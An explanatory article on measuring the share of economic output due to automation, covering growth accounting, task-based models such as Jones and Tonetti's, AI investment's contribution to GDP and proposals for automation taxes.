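# Can the share of economic output due to automation be measured?

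## Output, income and what counts as automation

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines and software. The share of economic output due to automation is the part of output, or of output growth, that comes from this transfer. The national accounts, which governments use to compute gross domestic product (GDP), do not record this share, so economists have to estimate it. Their methods differ in what they count and what they assume.

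The question now matters for tax policy. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Asad Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalog from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group. Current law taxes capital more lightly, so if automation shifts income from labor to capital, GDP could grow while the tax base shrinks. The catalog lists four automation taxes that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. OpenAI suggested "taxes related to automated labor" in a policy paper quoted by Fortune (2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants to draw on technology companies' profits to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

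A more detailed proposal, a House bill, would tax major AI companies on either the value of their tokens (the small units of data that AI models process) or their revenue from AI services, whichever yields more, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). The rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment. This is a tax on sales, and some of what AI companies sell doesn't replace any workers. Even this kind of tax base is hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

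Suppose a legislature wants to tax, or to share out among citizens, "what automation produces". It would first have to decide which of these it is asking:

- What part of today's output do machines account for?
- What part of the growth in output over some period came from automation?
- How much income did automation move from workers to the owners of capital?

People often confuse three quantities. The share of today's output produced by machines is a fraction of one year's total. The share of growth due to automation compares two dates and depends on an estimate of how the economy would have grown without it. The income that automation shifted is a sum of money, which can be large even in a year when output did not grow. A dividend paid out of extra growth would require the second quantity, while compensation for lost wages would require the third.

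### Value added and who receives it

An imaginary parcel depot charges delivery companies $2.5 million a year for sorting and spends $0.5 million on electricity, packaging and other purchased goods and services. The difference, $2.0 million, is its value added, as defined by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles the national accounts. BEA notes that value added summed across all industries equals GDP. Subtracting purchases keeps statisticians from counting the electricity twice, once at the power company and again at the depot.

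The depot employs 26 people at $50,000 each in wages and benefits, $1.3 million in all. Its labor share, the fraction of value added that goes to workers, is therefore 65%. The other $0.7 million, or 35%, is its capital share: the return to equipment, software, buildings and land, usually with pure profit included. (The example leaves out taxes on production, which BEA lists separately.)

The capital share is a poor guide to income from machines. For most industries, BEA calculates the non-labor part by subtraction, as "gross operating surplus", which includes depreciation, corporate profits and proprietors' income. A self-employed plumber's income is mostly pay for the plumber's own work, but it counts as non-labor income unless an economist reassigns it. Rent on a well-located building also counts as non-labor income.

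### The growth-accounting formula

Growth accounting splits output growth into a part for capital, a part for labor and a remainder:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labor share × labor growth) + TFP growth

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labor by 1%, with a capital share of 0.35 and a labor share of 0.65. Capital then contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.40 percentage points and labor 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points. Together they contribute 2.05 points, which leaves 0.95 points of TFP growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found these same average capital and labor shares for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023.

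The economist Robert Solow introduced the formula in a 1957 article, "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function". Applying it to the United States from 1909 to 1949, Solow credited about seven-eighths of the rise in labor productivity to technical change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still builds its productivity figures on this model. For 2025, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), BLS reported that output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6%, capital input by 2.7% and labor input by 1.1%. The two inputs combined grew by 1.7%, and TFP grew by 0.8%. (Rounding accounts for the missing tenth.)

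Some of these inputs are estimates. In the handbook of its *Office of Productivity and Technology*, BLS explains that it measures capital by adding up past investment, subtracting deterioration and multiplying the resulting stock by a rental price. Firms mostly own the capital they use, so no market sets that price and BLS has to calculate it. Labor is easier to observe, though for the broad sectors BLS also weights hours by workers' age, sex and education. Solow described the remainder as technical change, but BLS points out that it also includes gains from better management and economies of scale.

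The formula has no separate term for automation. When a company replaces workers with a sorting machine, the machine raises capital growth, the workers' departure lowers labor growth, and any cost saving appears as TFP. The 1.40 points for capital in the example above would include office towers and delivery trucks as well as sorting machines.

Suppose, for example, that the depot installs a machine that reads labels and routes parcels, at a cost of $200,000 a year, and dismisses six of its 26 workers. It handles the same parcels for the same fees, so its output is unchanged. Labor input falls by 23%, and capital input rises by 29% if the original $0.7 million all went to pay for capital. Weighted by their old shares of value added, the fall in labor reduces total input by 15 percentage points and the rise in capital increases it by 10. Total input therefore falls by 5%, and TFP rises by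 5%. This equals the $100,000 the depot saves each year divided by its value added of $2.0 million.

The depot's output has not grown, so automation's contribution to its growth is zero. Wages have fallen by $300,000, of which $200,000 now pays for the machine and $100,000 is extra profit, at least until competitors force the fees down. The labor share has dropped from 65% to 50%. It is harder to say how much of today's output is due to the machine. The answer could be 10%, which is the machine's cost as a fraction of value added, or zero, because 26 people sorted the same parcels the year before. The six former employees may also find work elsewhere and add to output there, but a study of the depot alone would not include that gain.

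The figures also depend on how the depot pays for the technology. If it rents the label-reading from an AI company as an online service, the $200,000 becomes a purchase from that company and counts as the company's revenue. The depot's value added falls to $1.8 million and its labor share is about 56%, although the same six people have lost the same work to the same kind of system.

### When an income share equals a contribution

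Growth accounting uses an input's share of income to estimate its effect on output, which requires two assumptions. One is that markets are competitive. In a competitive market, a firm hires until the last hour of work adds as much to the value of output as it costs in pay. If wages are 65% of value added, 1% more labor costs 0.65% of value added and, under competition, raises output by 0.65%. Labor's share of income therefore equals its output elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows from 1% more labor.

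The other assumption is constant returns to scale, meaning that 1% more of every input yields 1% more output. The labor and capital elasticities then add up to one, so economists can calculate capital's weight as one minus labor's share. In *Backward Growth Accounting*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2025) calls constant returns a "conventional wisdom" assumption that practitioners usually impose.

When firms have market power, income shares no longer measure how much each input contributes to output. Suppose that, of the 35% of value added that does not go to workers, 10 points are pure profit from high prices rather than payment for any input. With constant returns, the correct weights are then shares of cost, 25/90 for capital and 65/90 for labor, or about 0.28 and 0.72. Changing only the weights in the earlier example lowers capital's contribution from 1.40 points to 1.11 and raises TFP growth from 0.95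 points to 1.17.

Robert Hall tested the assumptions in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* (1990). If both hold, TFP growth measures only changes in what firms can produce from given inputs, and swings in demand for their products should not affect it. Hall found that this prediction fails "in a great many industries", and judged increasing returns and market power to be the main cause. This is a serious problem for estimating machines' contribution from the capital share, because the error is in the weight that the calculation uses.

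Even where the assumptions hold, the weights describe only the effects of small changes. A capital share of 0.35 means that 1% more capital would raise output by about 0.35%. Losing all the machines, buildings and software could reduce output by much more than 35%, since a depot, for example, would sort very little without its building.

### What counts as automation

Economists who study automation mostly define it by tasks, the separate pieces of work that go into a product. Restrepo (2023), in the research review *Automation*, describes it as the substitution of capital for labor in a widening range of tasks. Jones and Tonetti define a task as automated when it switches from labor to capital, which happens once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

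Two other changes look much like automation. Suppose the depot's loaders share a few handheld scanners, and the manager buys one for each of them. The depot now has more equipment per worker, which economists call capital deepening, but the same people do the same tasks. Or suppose the manager replaces a conveyor belt with a faster one. The old belt already carried the parcels, so no task moves from people to machines. Only the label-reading machine automates a task, because people used to read the labels. Yet all three purchases raise capital per worker, and a statistician who saw only the depot's accounts would find it hard to tell them apart.

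Automation can affect pay quite differently from technology that only makes workers or existing machines more productive. In *Modeling Automation* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that machines taking over further tasks always lower labor's share of national income and can lower wages. The other kind of technology has no such uniform effect. Restrepo also stresses that automation cuts costs, which raises productivity even as it takes work away from some people.

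It is hard to say when automating a task ends and improving the machine that does it begins. The depot's six label readers cost $300,000 a year. If the depot had bought the machine on the day the annual cost of machine sorting fell to exactly $300,000, the switch would have saved nothing. The $100,000 saving would have come later, as the machine improved and sorted each parcel for less. Whether that saving counts as automation or as better machines is a matter of definition. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automation accounts for none of past US productivity growth if one counts only the moment of switching, and for most of it if one counts the later improvement of machines on the tasks they took over.

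Nearly every estimate also uses the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. For capital and labor, σ is about 0.5 if firms use about 5% more machines per worker when machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages. Firms then spend less on machines relative to wages, because the fall in price outweighs the extra quantity. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 the share of income going to capital rises as machines get cheaper.

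An input can spread everywhere while its share of income falls, as has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of value added in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%, despite huge growth in computing power. They regard this as what one would expect with σ below 1. A tax base tied to the income of computers would therefore have shrunk as a share of the economy since the late 1990s.

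σ can also measure how easily one task substitutes for another. Faster label-reading does little to make up for a shortage of people loading vans, so σ between tasks is low, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. σ between capital and labor is higher, because when wages rise a firm can also switch whole tasks from workers to machines. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of it from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Some economists try to estimate automation's share of output by adding up what each kind of machine contributes, tracking tasks that move from people to machines, or measuring automation's effect on the demand for labor. Others argue that no single share exists because people and machines produce output jointly. In the debate over taxes, some would count robots or tokens directly and tax them by number, while others hold that governments can redistribute the gains from automation without knowing its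 share.

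## The case for adding up what each kind of machine contributes

The growth-accounting formula has one term for capital, which lumps sorting machines together with office towers. Economists can replace that term with separate ones for computers, software, industrial robots, other equipment, and buildings. Adding up the terms for machines that do work people used to do would give automation's contribution to growth. The approach is attractive because it needs little theory about tasks, and statistical agencies already collect most of the data.

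The calculation has three steps. The first two are to estimate the stock of each type of machine and its yearly rental cost, which BLS already does for its productivity figures. The third is to multiply the growth of each stock by its income share, which is the stock times its rental cost, divided by total income. If software accounts for 2% of income and its stock grows by 10%, it contributes 0.2 percentage points to output growth.

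Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, derive the rental cost from the condition that all types of capital earn the same return:

rental cost = price now × (1 + rate of return) − price next year × (1 − depreciation rate)

Suppose $1,000 of computers must return 5% a year. They depreciate by 20% a year, and the price of equivalent new ones falls by 10%. After a year they are worth 0.8 × $900 = $720, so they must earn $1,050 − $720 = $330. At the same return, a $1,000 share of a building that depreciates by 3% needs to earn only $80 if the price of new buildings stays the same. Each dollar of computers therefore counts about four times as much as a dollar of buildings.

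This method sets the rate of return so that the incomes of all types of capital add up to the whole capital share. It therefore counts any pure profit from high prices as income from machines and buildings.

### Half the fall in the labor share, a third of growth

Eden and Gaggl applied the method to BEA's detailed records of US capital. They grouped software, computers and related equipment, including home computers and phones, as information technology (IT). IT's share of income rose 3.5 percentage points, from 0.6% in 1950 to 4.1% in 2013, while the labor share fell 6.5 points. The income share of other capital also rose, but after 2001 buildings and housing accounted for all of that rise. If real estate is unrelated to automation, IT could account for about half of the fall in the labor share.

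Two shares that move in opposite directions do not prove that one caused the other, so Eden and Gaggl also built a model. In it, firms combine IT with routine labor (such as office and production work), non-routine labor and other capital. They simulated the economy with the actual fall in IT prices and the actual rise in IT depreciation, then again with both frozen at their 1950 levels. Cheaper IT lowered the labor share by about 3.5 points, again roughly half of the observed fall. They also credited it with about a third of output growth in recent decades:

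| Period | US growth in output per person (% a year) | Part due to cheaper IT (points) | Part as a share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 2.54 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 1990s | 2.40 | 0.24 | 10% |
| 2000s | 0.86 | 0.47 | 54% |
| 2010–2016 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 1950–2016 | 1.73 | 0.17 | 10% |

IT's share of growth rose from 10% to 54% more because growth slowed than because computers contributed more. IT's contribution doubled between the 1990s and the 2000s, while total growth fell by almost two-thirds. If growth had stayed at 2.40%, IT's 0.47 points would have been 20% of it. A payment tied to "the share of growth due to machines" would therefore have risen sharply in a decade of slow growth.

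These results also go beyond plain growth accounting, which attributes much less growth to IT because IT earns such a small share of income. Eden and Gaggl add an indirect effect, in which cheaper computers raise output and firms then invest more in buildings and other equipment. In the long run, this makes IT's contribution about 1.5 times as large. Without the indirect effect, IT's share of growth drops from 54% to 42% in the 2000s and from 36% to 23% in the 2010s. Both versions are defensible. The larger one estimates how much growth the country would have lost if IT had never become cheaper, and the smaller one counts only the IT itself.

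The labor-share result is more fragile. The model matches the data only if firms can substitute very easily between routine and non-routine workers, with an elasticity of about 8, which Eden and Gaggl consider probably unrealistic. When they set the elasticity at one-third, close to another published estimate, and let demand for routine work decline for other reasons, IT explained only about 2.0 of the 6.5 points.

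### Why a cheaper machine can do more and earn less

The income machines earn seems to be a poor measure of their importance. Computers' share of value added has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, yet Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

The parcel depot shows how this can happen. Its label-reading machine costs $200,000 a year, or 10% of value added. Suppose the price of machine reading falls by three-quarters. The depot has no use for four times as much of it, because the number of parcels has not changed. It might scan each label more carefully and use 20% more machine time, which would cost $60,000. The machine would then do more work than before, but its share of value added would fall from 10% to 3%.

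The income share alone is a poor measure of how much work machines do. Their contribution to growth is the share multiplied by the growth of the stock, so it can rise while the share falls. A 4.3% share and 10% growth give 0.43 percentage points, while a 3.0% share and 20% growth give 0.60.

The two sets of figures imply different elasticities of substitution (σ). Eden and Gaggl, whose data start when computers barely existed, estimate that σ between IT and labor is about 1.4 for non-routine workers and between 2.1 and 3.3 for routine ones. The decline in computers' share since 2000 points to a σ below 1. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) also finds values below 1 in data from 12 countries, with σ about 0.8 between IT and all other inputs and 0.4 between software and all other inputs.

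The trend for "computers" can also go up or down depending on whether the estimate includes software and on the year it starts. Bontadini and colleagues track software together with the research that goes into it, and find that its income share in the United States has risen sharply since 2017. However, most of the increase in digital capital's share took place inside the software industry.

### Forecasts: tasks affected times cost saved

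AI is too new to have a long record of stocks and rental costs, so forecasters use a related calculation. They multiply the share of tasks that AI could affect by the fraction of those tasks that firms will find worth automating, and then by the cost saving on each. The result is a forecast of TFP growth, because cost savings raise TFP, as they did at the depot.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with rounded numbers from an OECD study. AI affects 30% of tasks, firms profitably automate 20% of those, and costs on the automated tasks fall by 30%. Multiplying the three gives 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 1.8% over ten years, or 0.18 percentage points a year.

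In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of the evidence behind his inputs and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 points. A gap this large can easily arise because the method multiplies its inputs, so doubling each of three inputs makes the answer eight times as large. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, while the OECD researchers, working from similar data, used 35% of jobs.

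Both forecasts cover a decade that has barely begun, but some of their inputs are already out of date. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by US Federal Reserve staff, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. A fixed 2024 estimate of what AI can do is therefore likely to be too low.

Savings on single tasks, however, do not fully carry over into output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI coding tools greatly increased how much code people wrote but had a smaller effect on how much software they released. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app usage did not rise. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that the remaining human work limits the gains from AI.

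National data do not yet settle the matter. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but those industries' lead has not clearly widened. If AI had already been adding 0.7 points a year, everything else combined would have contributed only 0.1 points to the 0.8% TFP growth of 2025. That is possible, since nobody can observe what growth would have been without AI, but it would be a surprising coincidence.

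Bontadini and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that making and using software, including software research, supplied half of the 2% annual growth in US labor productivity from 2017 to 2024, and forecast that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year. But their historical figure covers all software, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The figure shows that software can contribute a lot, but not how much of that contribution came from AI. On present evidence, Acemoglu's inputs look too cautious, but the effect Aghion and Bunel predicted has not yet appeared clearly in the statistics.

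### Spending on AI is not output produced by AI

The largest numbers in news reports instead measure how much investment in AI adds to GDP. Suppose a technology company builds a data center for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion. Statisticians then subtract the $6 billion of imports, because people and machines abroad produced them, so GDP rises by $4 billion.

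Builders, electricians and equipment makers produced that $4 billion, not AI, and a stadium with the same domestic content would have added as much. The data center contributes as a machine only once it is running, through the AI services it sells and the output of firms that use those services.

Imports explain much of the disagreement about the size of this boost. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in technology and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, without subtracting imports. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called AI investment's effect on growth in 2025 "basically zero", according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. The analyst Joseph Politano put it at 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*. The same article reports that computing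 parts can make up three-quarters of a data center's cost and that most of this money goes abroad.

The effect also swings from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve staff estimates that AI-related investment contributed 0.75 points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and only 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed about 0.73 points of 2.1% growth, after a 0.45-point drag from net imports of computers and parts.

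Comparing whole years smooths out these swings. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimates in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that investment in computers and software accounted for 44% of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36% after subtracting net imports. He rounds this down to about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports roughly canceled out.

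A third is a reasonable estimate of AI investment's direct part in recent growth, but the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto and colleagues have to infer AI investment from broad categories that include ordinary office computers and power plants for other industries. The estimate also doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without the boom. Knightley notes that other business investment shrank year on year for six straight quarters while technology spending surged. Some of the builders and money would otherwise have gone into other projects.

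### Prices, hidden investment and the wrong machines

To measure how fast a stock of machines is growing, statisticians must separate changes in price from changes in quality. This is especially hard for AI. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of a token from leading models fell by about 25% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, but by 38% a year after adjusting for improvements in the models' abilities. The estimate uses only 19 model releases, so the adjusted rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 56%.

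The choice of price index can change AI's measured contribution to growth severalfold. US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to *Measuring the AI Economy*, by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, they estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Suppose AI services earn 0.2% of national income. For changes this large, economists calculate the contribution by multiplying that share by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. If AI output grew only as fast as spending, or 2.4-fold, the contribution would be 0.2 × ln 2.4, or about 0.18 percentage points. If it grew 21-fold, the contribution would be 0.2 × ln 21, or about 0.61 points. It is unclear whether a model that scores far better on tests is worth that much more to a firm that mostly uses it to summarize emails.

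Prices can also rise. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that US computer prices, after a long decline, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Higher prices therefore account for part of the extra spending on computers.

Much of the investment that makes machines useful is missing from the accounts. When a company adopts AI, its managers redesign jobs and its employees spend weeks learning new procedures. Bontadini and colleagues point out that official statistics mostly treat this effort as a current cost, although its benefits last for years. Measured productivity can therefore be too low while the company reorganizes and too high afterward, when the benefits arrive but the investment that produced them was never recorded. Rented AI doesn't count as the customer's capital either. When Bontadini and colleagues treated cloud payments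 as rent on capital, digital capital's share of income outside the software industry rose noticeably.

Better data would fix many of these problems, but types of capital would still not match automation, because they are based on what a machine is and not whose work it took over. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of the firms they studied used AI to augment workers' tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Industrial robots mostly fall outside Eden and Gaggl's IT category, because BEA most likely classes them as industrial machinery and only their software as IT. The method would count a laptop that the depot's manager uses to write letters, but leave out most of the cost of a robot arm that replaced a packer.

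## The case for measuring automation task by task

A task model starts from the work instead of the equipment. An economist lists the tasks that go into a product, such as reading labels, loading vans and keeping accounts, and records when machines took over each one. Joseph Zeira began this line of research with his 1998 article "Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth", in which firms replace workers with machines only where wages are high enough to make the machines worth buying. Later economists used such models mostly for theory, but Jones and Tonetti used one to measure how much of US growth came from automation. In their March 2026 draft, the share is zero under one definition of automation and 87% under another.

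### Production as a chain of tasks

In the model, a business makes its output from a fixed list of tasks. Machines and people can both do a task, but not equally well:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

total output = Z × [sum over tasks of weight × (output of the task)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Z stands for everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Enough machines can fully replace the workers in a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so a business that does one task very well still needs all the others.

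Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". Suppose a business has two equally important tasks, and machines become infinitely good at one while the output of the other stays the same. At σ = 0.3, total output rises by only about 35% (a factor of 2^(0.3/0.7)). At σ = 0.5 it would double, and at σ = 1 it would have no limit. As a practical example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

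Jones and Tonetti defend using a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks on two grounds. Nearly all published estimates of σ between capital and labor are below 1, and σ between tasks should be even lower. Computers' share of income has also been shrinking, which a low σ would produce.

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, even though people now do new kinds of work, such as repairing computers. They treat new work as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. They also have little choice in this model, because when σ is below 1, an extra task is an extra weak link and could easily reduce output. They tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and found that it was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions. In the simpler version,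 any growth from new kinds of work has to show up as better procedures or as a rise in Z.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing

A firm gives a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply, which means that

machine rental cost ÷ machine productivity ≤ wage ÷ worker productivity

If all four quantities change gradually, the two sides are equal at some moment, and the firm switches then. To see what this does to productivity, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into four parts:

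TFP growth = growth of Z + (capital share × machine improvement) + (labor share × human improvement) + switching effect

"Improvement" here means growth in productivity at a given task. The switching effect is proportional to the cost of doing the switched tasks with labor minus the cost of doing them with machines. Since the two costs are equal at the moment of the switch, the effect is zero. The paper's first answer is therefore that automation, in the sense of the switch alone, contributed nothing to TFP growth.

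Suppose the parcel depot replaces its six label readers when machine reading costs the same as they do, $300,000 a year, so its TFP does not change. If machine reading then gets 5% cheaper every year, the depot saves $15,000 in the first year, or 0.75% of its $2.0 million in value added. After eight years the machine costs about $200,000 a year. The cost of employing people to read the labels would probably not have fallen by a third over the same period, so the gain comes from giving the task to a technology that improves quickly.

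Switching from workers to machines has zero effect on TFP only if their relative costs change gradually. If, from its first day on sale, a new machine costs two-thirds as much as the workers it replaces, buyers save money immediately, and the switch raises TFP.

### Machines improved faster than people

The labor share equals one minus the capital share. Substituting this into the equation and dropping the switching effect gives

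TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the growth of Z plus human improvement. It is the TFP growth the economy would have had if machines had improved only as fast as people. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining term the automation effect.

Official statistics supply TFP growth and the capital share, but not how fast machines or people improve at particular tasks. To estimate this, Jones and Tonetti use labor-augmenting growth, the rate at which a unit of labor becomes more effective for whatever reason. They calculate it from output per unit of labor, adjusted for changes in the labor share. It was 2.3% a year for US private business from 1950 to 2023.

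Automation raises this figure even if nobody gets better at anything, because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If 100 people cover ten tasks and machines take over one, each remaining task has 11 people instead of 10. The size of the effect depends on the automation rate, which is the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year. Jones and Tonetti put it at 1.7%. In their model, the effect on labor-augmenting growth is at least the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), so

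baseline ≤ 2.3 − 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.3 − 2.4 = −0.1% a year

TFP grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. The gap between machine and human improvement is therefore

machine advantage ≥ (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35 = 3.7 percentage points a year

Jones and Tonetti report 3.6, because they calculate with unrounded figures.

A baseline of about zero means that everything except faster-improving machines had, on balance, almost no effect on TFP over 73 years. Jones and Tonetti defend this by asking how much better a college graduate today is than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. The answer is probably not much, and BLS has already removed the effect of more schooling from TFP. The argument is convincing for people's skills but less so for Z, which also includes better products. If Z added nothing, something must have canceled the gains from better products.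 Jones and Tonetti suggest that misallocation may have grown, with more capital and labor going to less productive uses.

The model explains why capital became less effective even though machines did not get worse. The same accounts imply that a unit of capital lost 1.0% of its effectiveness every year, and in 2025 the economist Alwyn Young found a similar decline. Automation spreads capital over more tasks, leaving less for each one, and this can outweigh the improvement in the machines.

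### Freezing automation in 1950

For the second answer, Jones and Tonetti imagine a history in which machines improve after 1950 as fast as they actually did, but do only the tasks they were already doing that year. Tractors and calculators get better, for example, but no machine takes over another task from a person.

In this history, the old machine tasks become very cheap. Because tasks are weak links, firms have little use for more of them, so the share of income that goes to capital shrinks. By 2023 it has fallen almost to zero, while the actual share was 42%. Machine improvement raises TFP only in proportion to the capital share, so the growth lost in a given year is

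lost TFP growth = (actual capital share − frozen capital share) × machine advantage

The loss averages about 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87% of actual TFP growth. With a machine advantage of 3.6 points, this implies that the frozen capital share averaged about 0.29 below the actual share.

The 87% is a share of TFP growth, which is only part of output growth. Jones and Tonetti take output growth to be about 3% a year in their simulations, so a loss of 1.0 point would be about a third of it. That loss is about six times the 0.17 points that Eden and Gaggl credited to cheaper information technology since 1950. One reason for the gap is that the frozen history removes every kind of automation after 1950, including farm machinery and welding robots.

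The figures of zero and 87% differ because they include different amounts of what happens after a switch. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if a company counts as new only in its first year, since Apple and Google grew mostly after that.

The starting year matters for the same reason. For four industries the frozen history begins in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up:

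| Sector and years | TFP growth (% a year) | Automation rate (% a year) | Machine advantage, at least (points a year) | Share of TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
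| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing, 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

The computer industry automated fastest, yet automation accounts for the smallest share of its growth. Its baseline, which includes improvements in the products themselves, could be as high as 9.0% a year. Agriculture lost less than private business as a whole partly because capital earned 65.5% of its income by 2021, and a share that large takes longer to shrink. The retail figure of 8.5 points is less reliable than the others because calculating it requires dividing by retail's capital share of only 0.20, which magnifies any error in the inputs.

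A law taxing "growth due to automation" would therefore have to specify a starting year. Far more growth would count as due to automation with an early starting year than with a recent one, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Expensive tasks first, and unchanged progress

The calculation assumes that firms, on average, automate the tasks that use the most labor. Suppose the depot's 26 workers do five tasks, an average of 5.2 people per task. Automating label reading, which uses six people, fits the assumption. If the machine had taken over a two-person task instead, the formula would have overstated how much automation concentrated workers in the remaining tasks. The baseline would then be higher than the formula implies, and the machine advantage could be smaller.

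Jones and Tonetti justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long calculations. Tasks use a lot of labor when people do them slowly, and machines should take over these tasks early. This is plausible for arithmetic and bookkeeping, but Jones and Tonetti have not yet checked it against data on actual tasks, though they note that other researchers could.

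The frozen history also assumes that machines and people would have improved at their actual rates even if machines could never take on new work. Jones and Tonetti concede that research effort would probably have shifted, and present the exercise as a way of accounting for growth. In their January draft, they also cited "the difficulty of doing anything else". The loss of growth could be smaller than estimated if engineers would have built better tools for workers instead, or larger if slower growth would have left less money for research.

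### How ChatGPT supplied the automation rate

No agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They considered hiring research assistants to read each industry's history, but decided this would take too long and that different people would judge tasks differently.

The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for a sector. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950 as well as today. For motor vehicles, the tasks included engine assembly and windshield installation. The tool was then asked what percentage of each task machines did in years ten years apart, and its answers were averaged.

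The automated share of tasks in private business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19%, a decline of 1.7% a year, which is the automation rate in the calculation above.

The average gives every task equal weight. Jones and Tonetti argue that this is correct in their model, because the productivity terms already reflect how important each task is. But the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If machines do five of ten tasks, the automated share is 50%. If the list splits one of those five into four smaller tasks, machines do eight of 13, or 62%, although the work itself hasn't changed.

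In the published instructions for motor vehicles, Jones and Tonetti also mistakenly told ChatGPT to consider what fraction of "farms" had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the request about agriculture. This may not have affected the answers, but it suggests how preliminary the numbers are. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary but would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

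### How far the answer moves

Jones and Tonetti recalculated their results for private business with other values of σ, and with half the automation rate:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machine advantage, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | none given |

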